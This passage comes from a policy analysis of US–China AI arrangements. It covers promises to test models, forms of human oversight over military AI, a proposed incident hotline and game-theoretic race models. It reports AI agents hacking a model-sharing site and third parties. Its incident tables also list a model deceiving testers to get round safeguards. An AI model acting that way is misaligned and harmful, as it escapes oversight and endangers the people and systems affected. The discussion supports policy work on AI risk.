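A critic could call the whole duty empty, because the other state cares whether a dangerous model gets out, and a promise that even the lax state keeps gives no assurance about that. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues similarly that Americans should not have to take AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". This concern is stronger between rival governments, which trust each other even less.

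One reply is that the promise can still change what happens inside each country. To keep it, a government has to name an office, hire people who can run tests, fit the tests into a release schedule and store the reports. Investigators could consult those reports after an accident, and the two governments could exchange them if relations improved.

China's recent history partly supports this reply. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry made recommendations and drafted a "self-discipline" pledge, and Singer traces China's later binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to that work. The American experience supports it less. CAISI had the staff, agreements with companies and a record of publishing reports, yet within a few months it lost two directors and stopped releasing reports. A promise to China might have given the centre's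 defenders an argument, but it would not have paid for the centre or protected its independence.

The reply works better for a more demanding clause than for the invented one. Each state could promise to name a public body responsible for testing, to have that body test every covered model, and to keep the full reports for, say, ten years. Without disclosing any results, these promises would make closing the testing office a visible breach, and a note in a developer's files, like the lax state's, would no longer count as compliance. The other state might still be unable to tell whether the office was doing its job.

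### Three kinds of human oversight

A safety evaluation happens at a particular time, but human oversight has to continue for as long as a system is running. Oversight can take three different forms.

A person can approve each target, payment or change to a computer network that an AI system proposes before the system acts. The person can instead supervise the system, which acts unless the person stops it. Or the person can set limits in advance, such as a place, a time and a type of target, and leave the system to act within them without further contact. Military writers often call the first two "in the loop" and "on the loop". Some would say the third leaves people out of the loop, although someone chose the limits.

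Each form of oversight can fail. Approval means little if an officer has five seconds and sees only a recommendation to fire. A supervisor needs a working radio link and enough attention to spot mistakes, which are easier to miss when one person watches more machines. Limits set in advance work only if the situation stays roughly as the person expected, so an order to attack every vehicle on a road could kill refugees if they start using it.

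The two governments' statements do not specify which of the three forms of oversight is required. The Lima statement calls for human control over nuclear use. Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding requires that people be "involved" in AI's military decisions and that AI not be "autonomous for major military actions". All three forms involve a person at some point, but the ban on autonomy is stricter and would probably exclude a system that only follows limits set in advance.

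### A launch order, a missile defence and a drone swarm

A nuclear launch order is the easiest case because it is a single, enormously important decision that a person can approve, and it is a "major military action" on any reading. But the Lima wording leaves at least two gaps. A president could decide in a few minutes based on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles, with no time to check it. Or a leader could switch on a system in peacetime that would launch automatically if an attack destroyed the government. A person would then have made the decision, but perhaps years before the launch and without knowing what had caused the attack. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2025) urged Trump and Xi to have their governments work out how to implement and verify the nuclear statement, and to bring in other nuclear powers. France and Britain had already issued similar statements.

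Missile defence is different because a warship may have only seconds to shoot down a fast missile, and an enemy may fire dozens at once to overwhelm it. An operator who had to approve every interception might lose the ship, so navies build automatic modes that a person supervises and can switch off. The nuclear statement does not apply to conventional interceptors, but Bessent's second test might. Shooting down one missile is not a major action, but defending a fleet against 100 missiles in the first hour of a war could well be one. If the ban on autonomy covered that defence, neither navy would be likely to obey it. An agreed text would need a narrow exception for defence against incoming weapons, since an automatic system can also shoot down an airliner.

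A drone swarm is the hardest case. Suppose a commander sends out 200 drones with orders to destroy any air-defence radar within a ten-kilometre square during the next hour, and the drones divide the targets among themselves. A human launched the operation, which satisfies Bessent's looser restatement that no major operation should be launched without one, but nobody approves the individual strikes. The commander may be able to recall the drones at first but lose that ability when the enemy jams the radio link, leaving only the limits set before launch. It is also unclear whether the "action" is the whole raid or each strike. A state could call every strike minor and leave all of them to the drones.

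| Case | Human control over nuclear use (Lima) | No autonomy in "major military actions" (Bessent) | Most practical form of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch order | Applies, but does not settle AI warnings or automatic retaliation | Applies | Approval |
| Missile defence | Does not apply to conventional interceptors | Unclear for a large attack | Supervision |
| Drone swarm | Does not apply to conventional drones | Depends on whether the raid or each strike is the "action" | Limits set in advance, with supervision while the link lasts |

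Both countries face pressure to move from approving each strike towards setting limits in advance. Scholars in each have suggested that AI could speed up combat until people can no longer control it, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. The Chinese writers call this a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call it "hyperwar". A promise to approve every strike would become harder to keep as weapons got faster, while a promise merely to be "involved" would be very easy to keep.

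### American and Chinese policy on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires evidence that the weapons work reliably under realistic conditions. The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters at the time of the revision (Breaking Defense, 2023).

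The word "appropriate" allows the amount of judgement to vary with the weapon. The American directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but exempts certain supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attack. This exemption covers the missile-defence case. A swarm that chose its own targets would normally need senior review, but could pass it.

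The 2023 directive may soon be revised. On 5 June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. The memorandum also calls for AI systems that are "steerable, and controllable", as the Congressional Research Service notes, so faster deployment need not mean abandoning oversight. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised directive appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best available guide.

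A U.S. Senate panel has also approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent reported new guidance on it in December (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

China has stated its position mostly in United Nations talks on conventional weapons. In 2018, it said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper, it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. The unacceptable class, which would be forbidden, covers only weapons with all five of these features: they are lethal, act without any human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately,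 and learn in ways that can take them beyond what people expect. China regards a highly autonomous weapon as acceptable if it stays under human control.

This would prohibit very little, although it sounds stricter than the American policy. The ban would not cover a swarm that its operator could recall or a missile defence that its operator could switch off. It is hard to think of an army that would want a weapon with all five features. The United States has refused to ban a category of weapon but has published a procedure for approving such weapons. China supports a ban in principle but does not appear to have published a domestic procedure in comparable detail. Kania (2020) observed that outsiders also find it hard to judge how advanced the Chinese weapons described as "autonomous" or "intelligentized" are.

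Differences in vocabulary add to the difficulty. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the two teams decided to write parallel lists of definitions, one American and one Chinese. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that they still had no agreed common glossary in October 2025, and that Chinese experts had begun to define "meaningful human control", a term their American counterparts did not use. Even close allies use different terms. The British defence ministry requires "appropriate human oversight", while the Pentagon writes of "judgment", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

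The two governments might make more progress if they set aside the terms "testing" and "human oversight" and specified who must do what in each case. They could agree, for example, that a named officer must approve any attack on another state's territory, and that a person must be able to switch off any automatic missile defence. Under either rule, each state could still keep its weapons and command arrangements secret.

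### Can secret oversight mean anything?

Promises of human oversight are harder to defend against the charge of emptiness than promises of testing. The best evidence of real control is how long officers have to decide, what their screens show them and how often they reject the machine's advice. Armies guard all of this closely. A state that promises to keep humans "involved" in each decision keeps its word even if an exhausted operator approves every recommendation without reading it.

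Armies work through written procedures, so a serious promise would have to become part of them. Someone would have to write the rule, train the operators, name the officer responsible for each weapon, and keep a log of what the system recommended and what the officer did. Engineers would have to build in the controls from the start, since nobody can recall a drone that has no radio receiver. Such procedures can last, as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has since 2012, through several changes of president. A 2023 revision even added a senior-level oversight group. But the United States did not adopt or keep the directive because of any promise to China, and a single memorandum reopened it in June 2026.

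An agreement could make the rule harder to loosen, because a president who weakened it would also be breaking a promise to a rival. This works only if people can compare the wording of the promise with the new directive. The Shenzhen understanding has no published text, so the officials now rewriting the American directive have nothing to compare it with.

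## How would an incident channel work between unequal powers?

A government can use an incident channel only by telling the other side something, whereas it can test its models or supervise its weapons for years without telling anyone abroad. Every real warning also reveals something about the sender. If the line that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 went unused for a decade, both governments would have kept their word, but neither would be any safer.

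How much an incident channel reveals depends on its trigger, the condition under which a party must warn the other. If the agreement says "Each party may warn the other of serious AI incidents", a state can keep every secret by sending nothing. "Each party shall warn the other within a day of learning that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights" would require it to disclose the theft. The state with more models worth stealing could expect to do so more often.

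### From detection to reply

A warning usually starts inside a company. In July 2026, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). In a case like this, the developer may notice the unusual traffic itself or hear about it from a victim. The other government doesn't yet know about the incident unless its own networks are among the targets.

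The company then reports to its own government. This report can include the model's name, the logs and the mistake that let the attack happen, because it stays in the country. Companies still have reasons to delay. Several state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI after the July hack, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank. A developer might also fear that officials would pass its secrets to a foreign rival, so a government that wants full reports would have to say in advance which details it would remove. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the American proposal for a channel gave the private sector no role.

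Next, officials decide whether to warn the other state. They can keep their arguments secret, and they can keep the incident secret too if they decide against a warning. An intelligence agency might object that a warning would reveal how it learned of the attack. A diplomat might want to send one anyway, because Chinese investigators who traced the attack to American servers could mistake it for an act of the American government.

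The message has to contain enough for the recipient to act on: roughly when the trouble started, what might stop it and what kind of system is in danger. The sender can leave out the names of the model and its developer, the training method, the model's test scores and how it learned of the trouble.

Someone at the other end must then read the message and understand it. An acknowledgement shows only that the message arrived, and even an acknowledgement may not come. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) examines Beijing's habit of leaving American crisis calls unanswered.

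A reply can also reveal sensitive information about the recipient. If China answered that it had found the same intruder in four power companies, it would reveal to the United States which Chinese companies were vulnerable and how well China could monitor them. If China said only that it was investigating, it would protect that information, but the United States would not know whether the attack had spread.

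### The IAPS proposals

The most detailed public designs come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In mid-2026, Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published provisional recommendations for a line that the two governments would use only for AI incidents. They argued that existing lines are too slow and lack people who can judge what an AI incident means. The telephone link between the two defence ministries, for example, requires 48 hours' notice. The two governments also have no shared definitions or procedures for AI incidents.

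The channel would be voluntary, with no enforceable duties on either state, and would carry only technical facts. Officials would exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep the line working. It would cover dangers that both states share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups. If one government blamed the other for an attack, they would handle the accusation elsewhere.

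Karson and Koh would have civilian agencies run the channel, because political quarrels are especially likely to interrupt military contacts. The State Department could lead for the United States, since it already runs the American end of a nuclear risk line, with technical help from CAISI. China's foreign ministry could work with the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, or the regulator could lead so that messages reached technical staff at once.

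Both pairings have weaknesses. Karson and Koh wrote before reports emerged that senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, so the American desk may lack the experts they had in mind. The Chinese regulator has far more experience judging what a chatbot writes than what it could attack. Asia Society warns that leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" if agencies cannot evaluate models and set thresholds.

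Three tiers would determine when and how the governments use the channel. Karson and Koh base the tiers on distinctions that the Frontier ModelForum, an industry body, draws between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Such tiers might range from a monthly exchange of general lessons, through prompt notice of a contained accident, to an immediate alert with experts on call on both sides. Most messages would then be in the lowest tier, where they reveal the least.

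They also expect Washington to object that China might demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They answer that neither side will use the channel as leverage if both fear an accident about equally. They see signs of this shared fear in China's 2025 national emergency plan, which places AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and in the American alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. But even if both sides are equally afraid, one government's messages could reveal more than the other's, so that government could want the channel to exist and still be reluctant to use it.

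In September 2026, IAPS published a broader plan, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. Karson Elmgren worked on both proposals. Notification is only one of the broader plan's four functions. The two governments would also develop shared definitions, regularly exchange information on risks and on their domestic rules, and consult each other after an incident to review what happened. A coordinating group under appointed representatives would oversee several subgroups, and the dialogue would start in phases. Godek and Elmgren took the format from the two militaries' consultations on safety at sea.

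The September plan gives companies seats in the subgroups, which partly meets Harjani's criticism. It also includes the armed forces, whereas the earlier proposal kept to civilian agencies. Existing defence lines would handle accidents with military AI in the physical world. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), an early proposal, gives the example of an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military wants China to know that whatever the drone does next is unintended. A civilian desk at the State Department would be poorly placed to deliver that message.

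The review after an incident could require more openness than the alert. An alert can be a few lines about what is happening, but a review is meant to explain why it happened, and an honest one might describe the model's abilities, the failed safeguard and the developer's own tests. Those are findings, the top step of the disclosure ladder. A state that was happy to send alerts might therefore treat the reviews as a formality.

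The Center for American Progress wants an "AI red phone" for urgent concerns but does not design one. Lucy Luo studied the feasibility of a US–China AI hotline during a fellowship at Pivotal Research, according to her Carnegie Endowment biography, *Lucy Luo*. Ruhl suggested that the two states could also announce major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems in advance. That would reveal much more than an incident alert, because the leading state would be announcing its progress even when nothing had gone wrong.

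### The 72-hour window

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from the Forbes website, suggests a reporting window of about 72 hours for companies. It does not propose that states warn each other within that time. New York's RAISE Act already has a similar window, and California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents".

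The 72-hour window therefore covers a company's report to its own government, which the IAPS channel depends on, but it may be too long for the channel. If a developer took all 72 hours to report an attack and officials took another day to decide whether to pass the report on, the other state would hear of the attack four days after the developer did. Ruhl imagines crises in which the two governments have only minutes. A short first alert within an hour or two, followed by a full report within 72 hours, would suit a channel better, though it would produce more false alarms.

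### What counts as an incident?

The September texts do not define "incident". In November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models. If so, it would exclude another of Ruhl's scenarios, in which China learns that an AI system from a third country is accumulating money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure.

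Karson and Koh define an AI incident narrowly as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is tampered with or misused, and so endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. The GCSP commentary has a longer list for companies, which includes theft of model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failed biological safeguards, deception that gets round safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits and a significant loss of control. The table applies both the definition and the list to invented cases.

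| Event | Karson and Koh | GCSP |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights but have not yet used them | Probably not yet | Yes |
| A model deceives its testers and gets round a safeguard inside the laboratory | No | Yes |
| AI agents break into one company's computers and steal data | Probably not, unless the danger spreads | Yes |
| A stolen model shuts down power stations in two countries | Yes | Yes |
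| A model's answers slowly become less accurate | No | No |

The Hugging Face hack, the year's best-known AI accident, was closest to the third case, so it might not have met the narrower definition. The two governments could still have discussed it in a routine exchange. A narrow threshold protects secrets and keeps the line clear for emergencies, but it excludes the near misses that the other side could learn most from. The longer list would include more of them, but it would also require the leading state to describe what its unreleased models had done in the laboratory.

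Politics also affects the definition. Shortly before the September talks, a post from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV called for separating a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress recommended starting from that distinction and agreeing on a narrow definition that could be expanded later. But the same ability can be both. A model that finds flaws in power-grid software is a danger to every country with a power grid and a valuable product for its developer. China could suspect that American warnings about such a model were really an argument for restricting Chinese models.

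### A stolen model attacks power companies

Suppose thieves steal the weights of a model that its developer has never released and use them to attack electricity companies in several countries. The government of the developer's country wants to warn the other power while revealing as little as possible. It might send this invented message:

> An unidentified group has stolen an AI model from a developer in our country. Since 02:00 UTC today the group has used it to attack electricity companies in at least three countries. Companies in your country may be among the targets. Our government did not authorise the attacks. The intruders enter through a flaw in the remote-access software named below. Disconnecting that software has stopped the attacks so far. Our duty officer can take questions on this line.

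The message does not name the model or the developer, but the recipient could still infer a good deal from it. What the recipient learned would depend on which country sent the message.

| Part of the message | What China could infer from an American warning | What the United States could infer from a Chinese warning |
|---|---|---|
| The theft | A leading American developer's security failed | China had a strong model that it kept closed, since nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download |
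| The attack on electricity companies | What American models can do at a minimum, perhaps months before Chinese models can | China may be closer to the frontier in cyberattacks than tests of its public models suggest |
| The time and the number of countries | How fast American agencies notice an attack, and perhaps which foreign networks they watch | How fast Chinese agencies notice one, which outsiders find hard to judge |
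| The software flaw | American agencies know about it, and may have known before the theft | Chinese agencies know about it, and may have known before the theft |
| The denial | Very little, since a guilty government would write the same sentence | Very little, for the same reason |

These inferences are uncertain. If a skilled gang did most of the work itself and used the model only to write emails, the attack would show little about the model. An analyst would combine the message with other evidence, such as copies of the malicious code from a damaged power station.

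The sender could reveal almost nothing about the model by warning only about the software flaw and leaving out AI. That would protect the power companies almost as well. But if Chinese investigators later found an American model behind the attack, they might conclude that the American government had launched it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that agreed contact points, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis, when miscalculation is the main risk. The most useful part of the warning for that purpose is the admission that thieves have an American model, but it is also the part officials would most want to delete.

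An American warning would create a further danger, because the thieves' copy of the model would be valuable to China. A Chinese agency that knew of the theft could look for the thieves' servers and keep the weights. American officials already suspect Chinese companies of copying American models. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones, a charge that China called groundless. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor in May that a channel with China would probably involve theft of intellectual property. The two states could promise to delete any stolen weights they recovered, but neither could easily check that the other had done so.

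The example also partly conflicts with the IAPS rule that the channel is not for attribution (naming a culprit), because "an unidentified group" is a weak form of attribution and may be wrong in the first hours. If the thieves were working for the Chinese state, the warning would have told them that the United States had noticed the theft. But the power companies could not wait for investigators to find out who the thieves were working for. A workable rule might be to warn whenever an attack threatens civilians in the other country, and to write "someone" when the sender does not know who is responsible.

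### Would warnings flow equally in both directions?

At first, the United States would probably have more to report. Its laboratories build the most capable models, so they tend to encounter new kinds of failure first. In July both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked third parties, and they paused the training of new models while they strengthened their safeguards. The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese Communist Party probably sees a rushed American model, rather than a Chinese one, as the greatest risk of uncontrollable AI. If Chinese laboratories reach the same abilities some months later, an American warning gives them those months to prepare and also shows them early what the next generation of models can do.

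The United States could give some of these warnings without revealing much new information, because the companies had already made the July incidents public. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has argued that honestly showing China what American researchers are observing is "a huge way to influence China". The Center for American Progress proposed opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face hack, followed by questions from the Chinese side. Answering them could easily reveal more than OpenAI had published.

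China might send fewer warnings even if it hid nothing, because many of its strongest models are open-weight and developers keep no record of what people do with a model on their own computers. If a gang in a third country used a Chinese model to attack a hospital, the hospital, its security firm or its government would know before the model's developer, which might first learn of the attack from the news. If each state had to report only on its own models, as EconoTimes described, China would have to warn about events it could not see. It would be better for whichever government first learns of an incident to send the warning, regardless of who built the model. The United States might then sometimes have to warn China about incidents involving Chinese models.

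Karson and Koh acknowledge that domestic reporting is weak on both sides. The best-known American reporting duties are in state laws, so a developer's report may reach officials in California or New York before it reaches federal officials. At the federal level, the US standards institute NIST (2026) titled the opening session of its May event on AI incidents "Sketching the Problem Space". China has put AI in its national emergency plan, and the GCSP commentary states that Chinese frameworks require rapid reporting of serious incidents. But China's compulsory assessment covers public services, and an accident could involve a model that a company uses only internally. Karson and Koh would set up the channel anyway and improve domestic reporting at the same time, because waiting for mature systems could take too long.

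The number of messages is also a poor measure of what each side learns. Former American officials argued in July that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). American companies publish a good deal about their accidents, partly because journalists, courts and legislators press them to. The United States could therefore learn more from one frank Chinese alert about a secret model than China would from ten American alerts about incidents already in the newspapers.

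An agreement could still give both governments the same routine duties. Each could name a duty officer, answer test calls within the same number of minutes and send a monthly message even when it had nothing to report. These duties would show that the line worked and that someone was answering it, but not whether "nothing to report" meant that no incident had occurred, that no company had told the government, or that officials had chosen to keep quiet. Each government could guard against the second possibility by requiring domestic developers to report serious incidents to the office that runs the channel.

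## Does the same rule cost a leader and a follower the same?

Answering test calls on an incident line would be a very small burden for either government. Testing every new model, or slowing down once models become dangerous, would take time and computing power, and in a technology race the side that gives up more of them loses ground. How much the leader and the follower each give up depends largely on what triggers the duty to test or slow down.

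### A worked example

A simple model shows how this happens. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the real gap. Two states improve their AI at the same speed, and the follower is three months behind the leader. A "month of progress" is how much either state improves its AI in a month when no rule slows it down.

The three-month lag can mean either a capability gap or a calendar gap. The capability gap is how far apart the two states' best models are on the same day, measured in months of progress. The calendar gap is how long after the leader the follower reaches the same level. Both gaps are three months while the states progress at normal speed, but a rule that changes the speed can change one gap without changing the other.

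Suppose each state promises to test every new model for a month before releasing it, while its engineers carry on with the next model. If both states comply, every release comes a month later and the gap stays at three months. The gap between released models falls to two months if only the leader complies, and rises to four if only the follower does. Either state would lose one month by complying alone, so a rule triggered by release is even-handed in this example.

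That result depends on the engineers continuing to work during each test. If they stopped, a leader that complied alone would lose a month with every release, and the follower would catch up after three releases. But if the follower trained its models on the outputs of the leader's released models, it would have to wait for those releases too, so the leader's month of testing might not narrow the gap at all.

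Now suppose the rule applies to a state once its models cross a capability threshold, and slows development by 10 per cent, perhaps because engineers must add safeguards as they go. The leader crosses first and is the only state bound by the rule for three months. In that time it makes 2.7 months of progress, measured at normal speed, while the follower makes three and reaches the threshold. Both then move at 90 per cent of normal speed, so the capability gap stays at 2.7 months of progress. The follower is still three months behind in calendar time, because it needs 2.7 ÷ 0.9 = 3 months to make that much progress.

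If both states slow to 90% of their original speed on the same date, the capability gap stays at three months of progress at the original speed. The follower now needs 3 ÷ 0.9 months to cover it, so the calendar gap grows to about 3.3 months.

| Rule | Whom it slows | Capability gap | Calendar gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 3 | 3 |
| One month of testing before each release (gaps between released models) | Both | 3 | 3 |
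| | Leader only | 2 | 2 |
| | Follower only | 4 | 4 |
| 10 per cent slowdown above a capability threshold | Leader alone for three months, then both | 2.7 | 3 |
| 10 per cent slowdown from a set date | Both at once | 3 | 3.3 |

The slowdown is identical in the last two rows, but who gains depends on the trigger. A threshold cuts the leader's advantage in capability, while a date lengthens its advantage in time. A follower should therefore ask for a threshold and a leader for a date. A trigger that slowed only whichever state had the world's best model would be far more lopsided. The leader would lose a tenth of a month of its lead every month and have no lead left after 30 months.

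In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) make a theoretical case for capping how fast a technology can grow when developers learn about it both by scaling it up and by waiting. Such a cap would bind only a state fast enough to reach it. If the leader moved at full speed and the follower at 80 per cent, a cap at 90 per cent would slow only the leader and halve the rate at which it pulled away from the follower.

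### Which gap matters?

In a military crisis, the capability gap matters most because it is the difference in what each side can do that day. A government that wants to use a new model to repair its own software before a rival can attack it with a similar one depends on the calendar gap, the time it has before the rival catches up. The threshold rule does not change that time, so it may disadvantage a cautious leader less than it first appears.

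A state's loss under either rule also depends on how much it minds its rival's progress. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient, ψ. At ψ = 1, only the lead matters. A year after the leader crosses the threshold, the leader has lost 1.2 months of progress under the threshold rule and the follower 0.9, so the leader's security falls by 0.3 and the follower's rises by 0.3. Under the date rule, each has lost 1.2 months, and neither state's security changes. At ψ = 0.5, states also value progress for its own sake. The leader's security then falls by 0.75 and the follower's by 0.3 under the threshold rule, while each state's falls by 0.6 under the date rule.

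These amounts are small compared with the three-month lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the leader's chance of winning, when both sides hold back, as 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. With Δ in months and σ set at 3, a three-month lead gives a 73 per cent chance. The threshold rule would reduce this to 71 per cent, and a month of testing by the leader alone would reduce it to 66 per cent. On these numbers, a rival's failure to comply would hurt the leader more than a badly chosen trigger would.

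A 10 per cent slowdown is also more than most safety advocates have asked for. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that their concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent. If that meant a 1 per cent slowdown, the threshold rule would cut the lead from 3 months to 2.97, or by about a day. The estimate is rough and comes from a persuasive essay, but the choice of trigger would matter much for the lead only if the true effect were several times larger.

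### Fixed costs

Even when the trigger is fair, a test can take a larger share of the follower's computing budget than of the leader's. A test that uses 0.2 units of computing takes 2 per cent of a leader's budget of 10 and 5 per cent of a follower's budget of 4. If progress slows in proportion, the leader moves at 98 per cent of normal speed and the follower at 95 per cent, so the gap widens by about 0.4 months in a year. Astral Codex Ten starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing, and at that ratio the same test would take a fifth of the follower's budget.

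Negotiators could set the cost as a share of each budget instead. At 2 per cent, the follower would spend only 0.08 units, but its test would be less than half as thorough, and the danger from a model does not shrink with its developer's budget. Sharing methods would be a better remedy. The leader usually has to invent the test for a new danger. If it publishes the method, the follower can reuse it some months later. The leader's larger models may also cost more to test, which would offset part of the difference.

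The poorer side is not necessarily the more dangerous one. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, giving each firm more resources always ends the race sooner, but whether it ends more safely depends on the number of competitors.

### Racing to the precipice

The worked example assumes that both states know the size of the gap. A clause that lets each state keep its test results private makes both less sure of it, and game theorists have studied whether this uncertainty is dangerous.

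*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30 per cent risk of disaster.

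A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success seems as bad to the team as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more in the race than cutting corners.

Suppose two teams both know that one is ahead by Δ, and the leader chooses safety level s. To draw level, the follower would have to cut its safety to s − Δ, so winning would be worth only s − Δ to it. Losing would be worth (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the follower to overtake. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader ahead by 0.3 can choose a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent risk of disaster, while a leader ahead by 1 can choose complete safety.

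When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks. With two teams, each one's safety is its capability divided by 1 + e, up to a maximum of 1. A weak team can win only against another weak team, so the risk is greatest when both are weak. In a third version, no team knows even its own capability, and all choose the same level of safety.

The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for two teams:

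| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and his co-authors stressed the surprising result that more information can increase the danger. Complete ignorance is the safest condition throughout, but two governments with large AI industries can hardly be completely ignorant, since they know a good deal about their own models. Their practical choice is between the last two columns, and which of these is safer depends on the conditions. When skill counts for less and enmity is moderate, as in the bottom row, the teams are safer if they know each other's capabilities.

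### Adding luck

In that model, the better score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allowed for luck by adding a number, m, that sets how decisive a small lead is. A performance lead of 0.3 gives a 57 per cent chance of winning at m = 1 and an 86 per cent chance at m = 6. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety greatly improves the chance of winning.

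They found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut their precautions to win when they learn they are close. With enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, the second effect dominates only when m, which measures how decisive the race is, is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge.

The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give follow the same pattern. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and when it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented this race. By contrast, the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October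 1957 publicly revealed a narrow Soviet lead, and President Eisenhower then prioritised an American satellite programme he had neglected.

These cases make the logic easier to follow, but they are weak evidence for it. The researchers chose one example for each combination of gap and secrecy and did not test the model on a wider set of races. The missile race also involved a deliberate Soviet bluff, which is different from withholding results.

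### How realistic are the assumptions?

Both models have a finish line and a prize for crossing it first. An article in Lawfare argues instead that military AI will be an ongoing competition with "only minimal rewards for temporarily gaining the lead", because digital technology is easy to copy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a rival could erase a substantial part of a lead by theft, even without stealing a whole model. If they are right, small leads are not very decisive, and Emery-Xu's results imply that openness would usually be safer than secrecy. But if an AI system could rapidly build better ones, a small lead might become permanent, and the case for secrecy would be stronger.

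The basic models also count only the winner's precautions. If the better score always wins, with enmity at 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the follower's is only 0.05. The follower loses, so its recklessness never causes a disaster in the model, but real followers release their AI systems too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome, the risk rose in all three information conditions, because each state bore the full burden of its own caution and received only part of the benefit. A leader therefore has good reason to want the follower to test its systems, even if the follower has no chance of overtaking.

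States may not learn about safety at the same rate either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes for simplicity that they do, and lists this as a limitation. Under a clause that keeps results private, the leader would probably learn more from its tests than the follower would from its own, because the leader would encounter new dangers first.

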